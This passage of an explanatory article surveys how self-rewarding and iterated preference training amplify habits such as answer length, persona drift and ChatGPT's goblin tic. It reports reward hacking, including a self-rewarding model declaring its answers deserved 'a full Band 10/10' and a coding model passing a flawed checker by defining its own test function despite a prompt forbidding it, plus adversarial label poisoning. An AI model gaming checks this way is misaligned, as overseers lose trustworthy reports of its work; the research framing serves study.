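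With CREAM, the consistency rate C rose from 0.73 to 0.92. Accuracy rose as well, but agreement between two versions of one model is not evidence that either is right. If both favour long answers, they will rank the answers alike and C will be close to 1, so the biased labels will count almost in full. C is also a single average over all prompts, so it discounts clear cases as much as near-ties. Wang and colleagues also tried comparing the current version with an outside reward model instead of the previous version. This raised Llama 2's accuracy after one round from 48.8% to 50.2% but hardly changed Llama 3's.

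### Longer answers in iterative DPO

Near-equal pairs can cause problems even when the judge never changes. Shen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO and used PairRM, a small fixed reward model, to choose the winners. When they replaced other models' answers in the training pairs with the policy's own, the trained model's average answer grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers, rose from 16.4% to 25.2%. Corrected for length, the win rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%, so much of the apparent improvement came with the extra length.

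The researchers then divided the same total amount of training data into more rounds. This improved scores but made answers even longer. Shen and colleagues note that answers also grew longer in earlier work on self-rewarding models.

They found that two answers from the latest policy are much more alike than answers from different models, and that the policy gives both a high probability. Their hypothesis is that PairRM can't rank such answers reliably, and that DPO makes overly large updates in order to separate them. Their own training objective, AIPO, changes the loss to

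−ln σ( β [ s − (1 + α)·s_ref ] ),

where s is the logarithm of the winner's probability divided by the loser's under the policy, s_ref is the same quantity under the reference policy, and α is a positive constant. At the start of a round, this gives more weight to pairs in which the reference policy already favoured the winner, and less to pairs in which it favoured the loser.

Like CREAM, the method uses the model's own earlier probabilities to check the labels. It can weaken labels that contradict those probabilities, but it would not catch a preference for length that the judge and the policy share.

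### Rewarding the majority answer

A model can judge its own answers by vote when questions have a short final answer. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers each question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. This needs no answer key, and the vote is often right because a model's mistakes tend to vary more than its correct answers.

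But the vote also rewards a wrong answer if the model gives it more often than any other. Suppose that on 60 out of 100 questions, the model gives the correct answer 70% of the time. On the other 40, it gives the correct answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. With one attempt per question, the model's accuracy is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. With eight attempts, it gives the correct answer at least once on about 93% of the questions.

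If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 60% with one attempt and falls to 60% with eight. For the 40 questions whose most common answer is wrong, the vote acts like the wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang built from a model's own mistakes. Once all the answers to a question agree, every GRPO advantage is zero, and the reward can't correct the mistake. In a real network, progress on one question can still change the majority on another, so 60% isn't a strict limit.

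*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) reports a similar loss of variety after training Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH-500 problems without their answers. When the only reward was for matching the majority answer, the model solved fewer problems at least once in several attempts, its reasoning became shorter, and its answers lost most of their variety. The paper argues that the learning process itself degrades the reward, because it rewards the model for conforming to its own earlier answers. The paper's method, EVOL-RL, improved accuracy while keeping the reasoning more varied.

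### Self-checking on logic puzzles

Self-judging does not always lead to collapse. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tests it on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so the researchers could compare a model's own verdicts with the correct ones.

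The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and then checked each solution several times. With a threshold of 0.6, a solution counted as correct if at least 60% of the checks approved it and as wrong if at least 60% rejected it. The program discarded the rest, which avoids the forced choices that CREAM tries to soften. Training with DPO then used pairs of one supposedly correct and one supposedly wrong solution.

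| Training of Gemma 3 4B | All puzzles solved | Puzzles with 6 to 8 people solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| One self-judged round | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Two self-judged rounds | 43.3% | 20.3% |
| Three self-judged rounds | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| One round with correct verdicts | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| One self-judged round, then one with correct verdicts | 53.2% | 30.2% |

Most of the benefit came in the first round. The third round added less than a point, which is within the variation between test runs. That result also used the best of several thresholds, and another threshold gave only 40.4%. Three self-judged rounds improved the model less than a single round with correct verdicts. Adding a second self-judged round before the one with correct verdicts didn't help, and the final result was 52.6%.

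How much a model improves depends on how well it can check its own work. A version with 1 billion parameters improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%. A 12-billion-parameter version that revised its solutions after feedback from its own checks reached 52.8%, almost the same as the 53.6% it reached when given correct verdicts. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-judging can bring out abilities the model already has but doesn't reliably teach it to solve much harder problems.

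When a model checks solutions to logic puzzles, its judgments can drift only so far because the puzzles have right answers, but nothing similar limits them when it scores its own style or personality.

### Sixty runs from one starting model

Zhong's *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (October 2026) describes what happened when a small language model rewarded itself without any criteria. Zhong calls the work "mostly a toy project rather than a thorough scientific investigation" and did not test most of the design choices separately.

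Zhong used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model with about 2 billion parameters. Training ran for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts, each used once, with 16 answers sampled per prompt. Most prompts concerned the model itself. They included questions about AI risk and the model's personality, welfare and inner life, along with moral dilemmas. After each answer, the program prompted the model for a reward from 0 to 9 and used that number to train the model.

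In 30 runs, the model was told in the request that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other 30, it was only asked what reward it would give its answer. The program also trained the model on its rating replies, but rewarded them only for containing a valid number, so the model received no direct reward for rating itself more highly. Its ratings could still change, because the same parameters produced both the answers and the ratings.

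The untrained model already rated itself generously. Zhong asked it for a grade in 248 cases. It gave a single number in only 71 of them, and 42 of those numbers were 9. Such ratings are little help in telling which answer is better, and GRPO's usual normalisation could turn even a chance difference in ratings into a full-size update.

All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each produced a somewhat different model. Some models claimed human-like feelings, some wrote of bliss or love for the universe, and one became a Party loyalist. Another produced strings of hyphenated words. One hacked its own reward by stating in its answers that they were complete and deserved "a full Band 10/10". The untrained model always identified itself as Alibaba's Qwen3.5, while trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama 3 to the Guardian Angel of China.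 Zhong found most of the trained models fairly consistent across questions.

The simple model with a positive b would predict this variety. A strong bias in the starting model would have pushed most runs the same way, while amplified chance differences send them in different directions. But random rewards can also make runs diverge, as the previous section described. Telling these two explanations apart would require matched runs rated by a frozen copy of the original model.

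Every time Zhong asked, the untrained model denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering. After training, many versions claimed feelings or consciousness, and a few claimed to suffer. Many also answered "Yes" to almost any question, so Zhong filtered out the models that did this excessively. Even after filtering, the claims are poor evidence about what the models are like inside, because they depended on which training run produced the model.

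### Retraining a separate reward model

When people label the policy's latest answers and developers retrain the reward model on those labels, information about quality enters the loop from outside. The new labels cover the unfamiliar answers that a fixed reward model tends to misjudge, so retraining can teach the model which ones it had overrated.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied how well this works over four iterations. A gold judge with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. In each iteration, the latest 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold judge chose the winners. The researchers then trained a new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty. They ran most configurations with eight random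 seeds.

Over-optimisation shrank with each iteration as the reward models came closer to the gold judge. For most methods, the gains became small after three iterations. A little over-optimisation remained in every configuration after the fourth.

Reward models trained on the comparisons from all iterations led to much higher gold scores than those trained on only the latest comparisons or on a sample of constant size. A likely reason is that the old comparisons still train the reward model to penalise earlier tricks. Without them, a new reward model can fail to penalise those tricks, and the policy can return to them. However, training on all the comparisons takes more compute with each iteration.

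The researchers also tested whether the policy should continue from its latest version, restart from the original model, or start from an average of the two models' parameters. Restarting was robust, while the other two options often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an early iteration.

If each iteration continues from the last model and uses it as the reference, the effects of all the reward models add up, whereas if each iteration restarts from the original model, only the latest reward model has an effect. Suppose the first reward model wrongly favours a habit and raises it from 1% to 11% of answers, and the second is neutral. If training restarts from the original model, the habit goes back to 1%. If training continues from the previous model, the habit stays at 11%, because the second reward model neither favours nor penalises it. To remove the habit, the second reward model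 would have to score answers with it below other answers.

Restarting also discards what the policy learned in earlier iterations, except what it can relearn from the new reward model, so Wolf and colleagues describe restarting as robust but less flexible. Another risk of continuing is that the policy's answers may become so uniform that later iterations have little to select from.

The experiment shows that retraining can remove errors the reward model makes in imitating the gold judge. It doesn't show what happens to the gold judge's own errors, because the same judge both supplied the labels and measured success.

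### A bias that new labels were slow to remove

New labels can fail to correct a bias even when the labeller doesn't share it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested repeated retraining on a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. In each later iteration, they sampled answers to 2,560 new prompts from the best policy so far and added GPT-4.1's rankings of them to the earlier data. They then trained a new reward model and restarted the policy from the initial model, much as Wolf and colleagues recommend.

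In the first three iterations, the share of answers containing the word rose quickly towards 100%. It rose more slowly in the fourth, and in the fifth the new reward model largely suppressed the increase. But the policy's win rate against the initial model also improved more slowly in the fifth iteration, so the reduction in bias came with slower gains in quality.

The delay arose because the new comparisons came from the best policy, which used the word in nearly every answer. In most new pairs, both the winner and the loser therefore contained it. Anything the word adds to both rewards cancels out, so these pairs neither reward nor penalise it. They dilute the earlier data, in which the word appeared far more often in the winner alone, and they may help the reward model recognise quality without relying on the word. Correcting the preference directly would require good answers without the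 word, which the policy had almost stopped producing.

### What new labels can and can't correct

Let P be the share of comparisons in which raters choose an answer with a habit over one that differs only in lacking it. As with agreement earlier, a reward model retrained on enough of these comparisons gives the habit an advantage of ln(P/(1 − P)). Retraining therefore removes any preference that arose only in the old reward model and keeps any that the raters have.

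If P is 50%, the advantage disappears. If it is 53%, an advantage of about 0.12 points remains no matter how often developers retrain. With β = 1 and a policy that continues from its latest version, this advantage would raise a habit from 1% to 50% of answers in about 38 rounds. If the policy restarted from the original model each time, the share would stay at 1.1%. When a model grades itself, P comes from the model and can change with every update, so retraining only captures its current preference.

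The training data must also show the raters' preference. In a separate test, Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, only one of which contained "AI", and it chose the answer without the word 79.4% of the time. A reward model trained on enough such pairs would have deducted about 1.3 points for the word. In the pairs used to train the reward model, however, better answers tended to contain the word, and the reward model learned to favour it. Developers can create pairs that show the preference by editing the habit out of some answers before labelling, or by comparing the latest policy's answers with answers of similar quality from the original model.

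## How a rewarded habit spreads to other contexts and later models

A model uses the same parameters to produce all its answers, so a habit rewarded in some conversations can appear in others where nobody rewarded it. Developers also often train new models on an earlier model's answers, so the habit can appear in models trained after the reward is removed. The best-documented case is ChatGPT's use of creature words.

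### Creature words in ChatGPT

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look alarming at the time because both words were still rare.

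The increase was much larger with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and OpenAI found that most of it came from one setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which was set by a *system prompt*, instructions that the developer places before the user's message. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for a playful mentor who uses humorous language to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its average response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt itself accounts for some of this difference, and people who choose a nerdy personality may also talk about fantasy games more often.

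To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task that did and didn't contain the two words. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with the words. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the score differences, so outsiders can't calculate how strongly the reward favored the words.

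The comparison also does not establish whether the judge favoured the words themselves or the playful answers they tend to appear in. The words can spread either way, as the covariance condition shows, but the right fix depends on which one it was. If playfulness earned the extra reward, another playful tic could replace the goblins.

### Spread between prompts

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the two words rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. While a word is rare, multiplying its share by some factor adds the logarithm of that factor to its log-odds. One would therefore expect equal proportional growth if training changed parameters that add the same amount to the word's log-odds under every prompt. The absolute effects would still differ greatly. A word that rose from 1% to 5% of answers under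 one prompt might rise only from 0.01% to 0.05% under another.

The habit spread to ordinary conversations much less in deployed models than the training measurements alone would suggest. An OpenAI chart shows that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the use of "goblin" rose by 3,881% for the Nerdy personality, 737% for Quirky, 265% for Friendly and 64% for the default, and fell for Efficient and Professional. On the logarithmic scale, that is an increase of 3.7 for Nerdy but only 0.5 for the default. Other parts of training may have suppressed the words in plainer styles, or the mix of users and topics may have changed between the two models.

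In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained habit spreads to other system prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on answers that all contained the word "goblin", always with the same system prompt, and then measured how often the models used the word under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen used the word in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. Llama used it in 60.1% and 50.5%, respectively.

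When the researchers trained with a prompt called "Playful Mentor", which resembles Nerdy, the habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt. Its rate there was 61.9 points higher than the average under other prompts. When they trained with the helpful-assistant prompt, the gap was 16.6 points.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona, a typical way of answering that influences the model under every prompt. If the training prompt calls up a persona close to this default, training changes the default, and the habit spreads. To measure closeness, they averaged the model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts, once with each prompt and once with no system prompt, and compared the averages. Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, habits trained under prompts further from the default tended to stay more local, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

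An intervention supports this explanation. While training Qwen to use the word under the helpful-assistant prompt, the researchers penalised any change in its answers without a system prompt. The word then appeared in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt but in only 4.5% under other prompts, which the penalty did not directly cover.

On this evidence, a habit rewarded only under a playful persona should spread less than one rewarded in ordinary conversation, but a model's training history can change that. When Zhao and colleagues first taught the goblin habit with no system prompt and then continued under more distinctive prompts, the gap between the training prompt and the others shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Some of this drop is expected, because the first stage had already made the word common everywhere. In a cleaner test, which used different behaviours in the two stages, goblin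 training with no system prompt reduced the gap for sycophancy learned later from 20.7 points to 7.4. If the same holds for deployed models, a habit that has entered the default style makes it easier for later habits to spread beyond the personality in which developers reward them.

The goblin tests relied on imitating examples, whereas OpenAI's case began with a reward. Zhao and colleagues also tested rewards by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems. A flaw in the checker let a program pass by defining its own test function and running it. Under the training prompt, the share of answers that exploited this flaw without solving the problem rose from zero to 49.8%. It also rose to 41.8% with no system prompt and to 53.6% under a prompt that forbade the trick. Rewarded behaviour can therefore spread across prompts within a single training run, without anyone reusing the model's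 answers.

### Reuse of answers as training data

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop between training stages. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a creature word. The word then becomes more common in the answers the model writes during reinforcement learning. Developers use some of these answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A model trained on them produces the word even more readily.

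Imitation alone reproduces a habit at the rate found in the examples. The loop amplifies the word only if something favours it again, such as another round of reward or a judge that selects the most playful answers as examples.

Reuse can also move a habit from one context to another. In an invented example, creature words appear in 10% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of all others. Developers assemble a fine-tuning set in which 5% of the examples come from Nerdy conversations, but they leave out the system prompts. The share in the new set is then

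0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%.

A model trained on this mix of examples would use the words about six times as often in ordinary conversation as the old model did, with no reward involved. OpenAI has not said whether it used such a mix.

The example also shows why removing the reward doesn't remove the habit. A neutral judge leaves the habit in place, as a retrained reward model does. A KL penalty can even preserve it, because the reference policy now has the habit too, and training would penalise the policy for dropping it. To bring the share back to 0.1%, developers would have to penalise the words or remove them from the examples.

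OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, the model used these words more often than GPT-5.4 did. It appears to have inherited the habit from the data, but its training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may have been active in that training too. If so, the habit could have spread between prompts again.

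Separating the two explanations would take four otherwise identical training runs, one for each combination of including or omitting the Nerdy reward and the creature-word examples. OpenAI reports no such comparison. Its evidence from the reward audit, the parallel rise with and without the prompt, and the examples in the data makes it plausible that the reward started the growth, but doesn't show how much each route contributed. OpenAI was also investigating its own product and did not publish the data or training details others would need to check the result.

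### The fixes and their effects

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then used the words less. Since Nerdy had produced two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin", moving its users to other personalities would cut the total by about two-thirds even if the model stayed the same. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the habit had weakened in the model.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured the words and filtered creature words out of the data. It expects this to make them less likely to appear where they don't belong, but its account includes no before-and-after figures. Filtering by word is also difficult. OpenAI also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics, which a filter for the original two words would have missed, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

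These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that the instruction appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI had posted publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the public discovered it there before OpenAI explained it. Such an instruction does not change the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove it to bring back the creature references.

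A small independent test found little sign of the goblin habit in GPT-5.5. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports ten answers from each of five GPT models to short questions. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. In answers about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the later models never did. The post treats these results as evidence against preference training as the cause.

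That conclusion goes further than the test allows. OpenAI described a habit of using creatures in metaphors, and a request for a single word does not call for a metaphor. Ten answers are also too few to detect a mild habit. If 5% of answers contained a goblin, ten answers would contain none about 60% of the time. One reader replied that GPT-5.5 had brought up goblins every other turn in a ChatGPT conversation with instructions to be wry. That is only an anecdote, but it fits a habit that depends on the style of the conversation. The post also mentions evidence for the habit from LM Arena, a site where users compare models, based on its traffic.

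The same test gives a rough idea of how the Codex prompt, with its instruction against creatures, affects other models. On the favourite-word question, the prompt reduced GPT-5.2's goblins from eight to zero and GPT-5.4's from three to zero. But when the question asked for a creature starting with "G", GPT-5.4's goblins rose from zero to three. The prompt contains many other instructions, so these changes don't isolate the effect of the one against creatures.

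### Traits carried by unrelated data

Filtering out creature words works only if the words themselves carry the habit from one model to the next. Cloud and colleagues cast doubt on this in 2025, when they reported what they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, only on those numbers, which no word filter could catch, and it also tended to name that animal as its favourite.

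Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined when this happens. For each animal, a teacher wrote 10,000 sequences, and a program removed everything except correctly formatted three-digit numbers. The researchers trained students with *LoRA*, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a number called the rank. They then asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The table shows the rate after training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The ChatGPT prompt told the Qwen model that it was ChatGPT.

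| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The preference passed strongly to the student only when training and testing used the same prompt naming an assistant. The best rank for the trained add-on varied by animal, from 8 for cats to 64 for eagles, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the model's parameters instead of an add-on, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1.

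The paper's title may be too strong, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. Still, an effect this sensitive to settings probably doesn't explain a habit that lasted through several generations of ChatGPT. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained the creature words themselves, and ordinary imitation is enough to pass those on.

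### Words that raters slightly prefer

OpenAI traced the mentions of goblins to one reward for one personality. Other verbal habits, such as many chatbots' frequent use of "delve", appear in ordinary conversation and have no such obvious source.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason. ChatGPT-3.5 used 21 of these words, including "delve", more often than human authors did. The words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and earlier scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so training data of that kind probably wasn't the cause. The evidence that human feedback was the cause was mixed. ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable than human ones to a version of Llama 2 trained with fine-tuning and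 human feedback, but not to the base model. An online experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of "delve".

A follow-up paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared two versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, one before and one after instruction and preference training. Each continued about 9,850 abstracts from 2020. The trained version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base version. Of 32 overused words discussed in earlier papers, 28 were more common in the trained version. The biggest increase, more than 8,000% for "nuanced", is less reliable because the base version used the word only once or twice in its whole output (0.6 per million words). The trained version also received other training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of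 preference training.

Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer the suspect words. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants chose between two abstracts of about the same length and content, one with many of these words and one with few. After excluding careless or overly fast participants, the researchers had 4,039 ratings, and 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of these words.

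A reward model would turn a preference of 52.4% into an advantage of about 0.10 points. With β = 1 and a moving reference, this gives the same tilt of 0.1 per round as in the earlier examples. The 29-fold rise of "underscore" would take about 34 such rounds, or one exact round with β at about 0.03. But the researchers chose the 30 pairs with the largest differences in wording, so a single word would earn a much smaller advantage.

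The preference also may not be real. The significance test behind the headline result treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20 of them. A second analysis in the paper allows for differences between participants and between pairs, and its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. This gives a 95% interval of 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes 50%, meaning no preference.

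Raters' tastes may also have changed since developers collected the data that shaped these models. In pairs where the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may now stand out to readers, as "delve" does. If so, training on ratings collected today would make the most conspicuous of these words less common while still favouring those that readers haven't yet noticed.

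## What limits the build-up

If nothing counteracts it, a steady tilt of 0.1 per round raises a habit from 1% to 50% of answers in 46 rounds. Developers can counteract the tilt by penalizing the policy for moving away from the original model or by adding outside data. They can also combine several judges, stop training early, or count specific features during training.

### Speed and distance

When the reference is the latest policy, a habit worth δ points gains δ/β in log-odds per round, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. Doubling β halves the gain, so the habit takes 92 rounds to build up instead of 46. A penalty a hundred times as strong lengthens the build-up to 4,600 rounds but doesn't prevent it, because the penalty applies only to the distance from the previous round's model, which already has the habits that earlier rounds produced.

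Limiting the distance takes a second penalty, this time against the original model π_0. Each round then maximises

average reward − β·KL(π ‖ π_t) − β₀·KL(π ‖ π_0).

The solution follows in the same way as the exponential tilt:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−α) · π_0(y)^α · exp( r(y)/(β + β₀) ), with α = β₀/(β + β₀).

Let h_t be the amount by which t rounds have raised the habit's log-odds, and let d = δ/(β + β₀). The formula becomes

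h_{t+1} = (1 − α)·h_t + d.

Each round keeps a fraction 1 − α of the accumulated shift and adds a tilt d. Starting from zero, this gives

h_t = (d/α) · (1 − (1 − α)^t),

which levels off at d/α, where the pull back equals the new tilt. With d = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the shift stops at 1, and a habit that started at 1% settles near 2.7%. It covers half the distance in about seven rounds.

| Pull towards the original, α | Final shift in log-odds | Final share of a 1% habit |
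|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.5% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 60.0% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2% |

The final shift, d/α, equals δ/β₀, so it depends on the penalty against the original model (β₀) but not on the penalty against the latest policy (β). β only affects how fast the shift builds up. Restarting every iteration from the original model corresponds to α = 1, so the shift never exceeds the tilt from a single round.

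An anchor also limits random drift. With fresh noise of 0.5 per round and no anchor, the accumulated noise reaches 5 after 100 rounds and keeps growing. With α = 0.1, it levels off at about 1.15. The steady shift of 1 is smaller than this noise, so the habit's share typically varies between about 1% and 8%.

A model that grades itself needs a stronger anchor. If the judge's preference grows by b for each unit of shift, the recursion becomes h_{t+1} = (1 − α + b)·h_t + d, and the shift levels off only if the anchor strength α is larger than b. With b = 0.1, an anchor of 0.1 only cancels the feedback, so the shift grows by the same amount, d, each round. With an anchor of 0.2, the shift would level off at 2.7%.

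### An anchor for image models

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* adds such an anchor to a loop with a moving reference. The method, Centered Reward Distillation (CRD), trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a public image generator. It approximates the KL penalty by averaging the squared difference between the trained model's predictions and the original model's at randomly chosen noise levels.

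The anchor is the original model with *classifier-free guidance*, a common technique that compares predictions made with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Without guidance, the original model produces much worse pictures, so a strong pull towards that version would lower quality. CRD also multiplies the strength of the anchor by the picture's reward, which ranges from 0 to 1. The pull is therefore strongest on high-scoring pictures, where the model might be exploiting a loophole, and low-scoring pictures can change freely.

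The table shows results for training with a reward for legible text. ImageReward, a model of human preferences that was not used in this training, scored pictures for a different set of prompts.

| Training method | Text accuracy | ImageReward score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| AWM without guidance | 0.97 | −0.64 |
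| AWM with guidance | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 |
| CRD | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The clearest comparison is between Flow-GRPO, an adaptation of GRPO to image models, with and without the penalty. The penalty lowered text accuracy by 0.01 and raised the ImageReward score by 0.37. When the model was rewarded for producing the right objects, colours and counts, the penalty raised the ImageReward score from 0.44 to 1.03 and left the task score at 0.95.

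CRD kept the original model's ImageReward score, while DiffusionNFT, which also uses a moving reference, lost 1.68 points. But the two methods differ in more than the anchor. Part of CRD's advantage may come from the guidance built into its anchor, because guidance alone made a similar difference to AWM, another method in this family. In a fairer test, the paper added the anchor to DiffusionNFT. The reward stayed high and fewer pictures had blank white backgrounds, although the evidence on quality is only a set of sample pictures.

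### Mixing in outside data

Models that learn by imitation have no KL penalty, but outside data can serve as the anchor. In the version of the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analyse, a share s of the training data consists of curated outputs from the current model, and the rest comes from a fixed reference distribution, such as real photographs:

p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − s)·p_ref(x) + s·p_t(x)·H(x).

H(x) is the factor by which the chooser's selection multiplies an output's probability. With many candidates per choice, a habit worth δ points therefore follows

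p_{t+1} = (1 − s)·p_0 + s · p_t·exp(δ) / (1 − p_t + p_t·exp(δ)),

where p_0 is its share in the outside data. For p_0 = 1% and δ = 0.1, the habit settles at these levels:

| Curated outputs in the training data | Final share of the habit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 7.6% |
| 95% | 48% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

While a habit is rare, each round multiplies its share by about s·exp(δ), where s is the fraction of the data made up of curated outputs, and adds a little from the outside data. The habit stays fairly rare as long as that factor is below 1. For δ = 0.1, the factor reaches 1 when s is 90.5%, which is why the habit's share rises steeply when s is above 90%.

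Outside data also caps how often the model can show the habit, which a KL penalty does not do. If half the training data comes from outside and 1% of that outside data shows the habit, the model can't show it in more than 50.5% of its outputs, however strongly the judge prefers it.

Ferbach and colleagues prove two general bounds, using λ = s/(1 − s), the number of curated outputs per outside example. If the first model equals the reference distribution, the average of exp(r) exceeds its reference value after every round by at least

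λ/(1 + λ)³ · ((N−1)/N) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r_max),

where N is the number of candidates per choice and the variance is over the reference distribution. So outside data slows the pursuit of reward without stopping it. The guaranteed gain is largest when a third of the data is curated and shrinks above that share, even though the actual gain in the example keeps rising.

The second bound limits the distance from the reference. If λ < 1/(N − 1), then

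KL(p_t ‖ p_ref) ≤ −ln( 1 − λ(N − 1) )

in every round. With pairwise choices and a third of the data curated, the limit is 0.69 nats. But the condition is strict. It requires less than half the data to be curated when N = 2 and less than a quarter when N = 4. It therefore doesn't cover the examples in the table, which come from iterating the update directly.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, real photographs made up two-thirds of the data and kept the class shares roughly even. The average reward still rose at first, then levelled off, as the theory predicts.

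Outside data limits the build-up only if it stays free of the habit. Ferbach and colleagues note that LAION-5B, a large set of web images, already contains generated images. If the habit's share in the outside data rose from 1% to 5%, the 50% mix in the example would settle at about 5.5% instead of 1.1%.

### Manipulated choices

An anchor is less useful when some of the people choosing outputs do so maliciously. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) extends the theory to a mixture of genuine and malicious users. Retraining still raises the genuine users' reward if the outputs that malicious users favour also tend to please genuine users, but it can lower that reward if the two groups' preferences are negatively correlated.

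One experiment tested this by repeatedly retraining an image model on CIFAR-10. In each round the model generated 50,000 pictures, and simulated users selected 25,000 of them for the next round. The users ranked the ten classes, from airplanes at 10 points down to trucks at 1. When the users chose honestly, the model produced more and more airplanes.

The researchers then reversed 20% of the preference labels. When they picked the labels at random, the model still made a fair number of pictures from the favourite classes, though results varied considerably between runs. When they picked the labels to do the most harm, the model produced mainly the least popular classes. After one round, the average reward was 6.36 with no labels reversed and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the targeted attack. An even mix of all ten classes would score 5.5, so the attack removed nearly all of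 the first round's gain.

Adding real photographs in various proportions brought the class shares closer to the real data, but didn't move the model towards the classes that users preferred. Wei and Zhang conclude that a limited amount of real data is not enough to defend against such an attack. This is consistent with the recursion. If manipulation turns the tilt from d to −d, an anchor stops the decline at −d/α, but only better feedback can make the tilt positive again.

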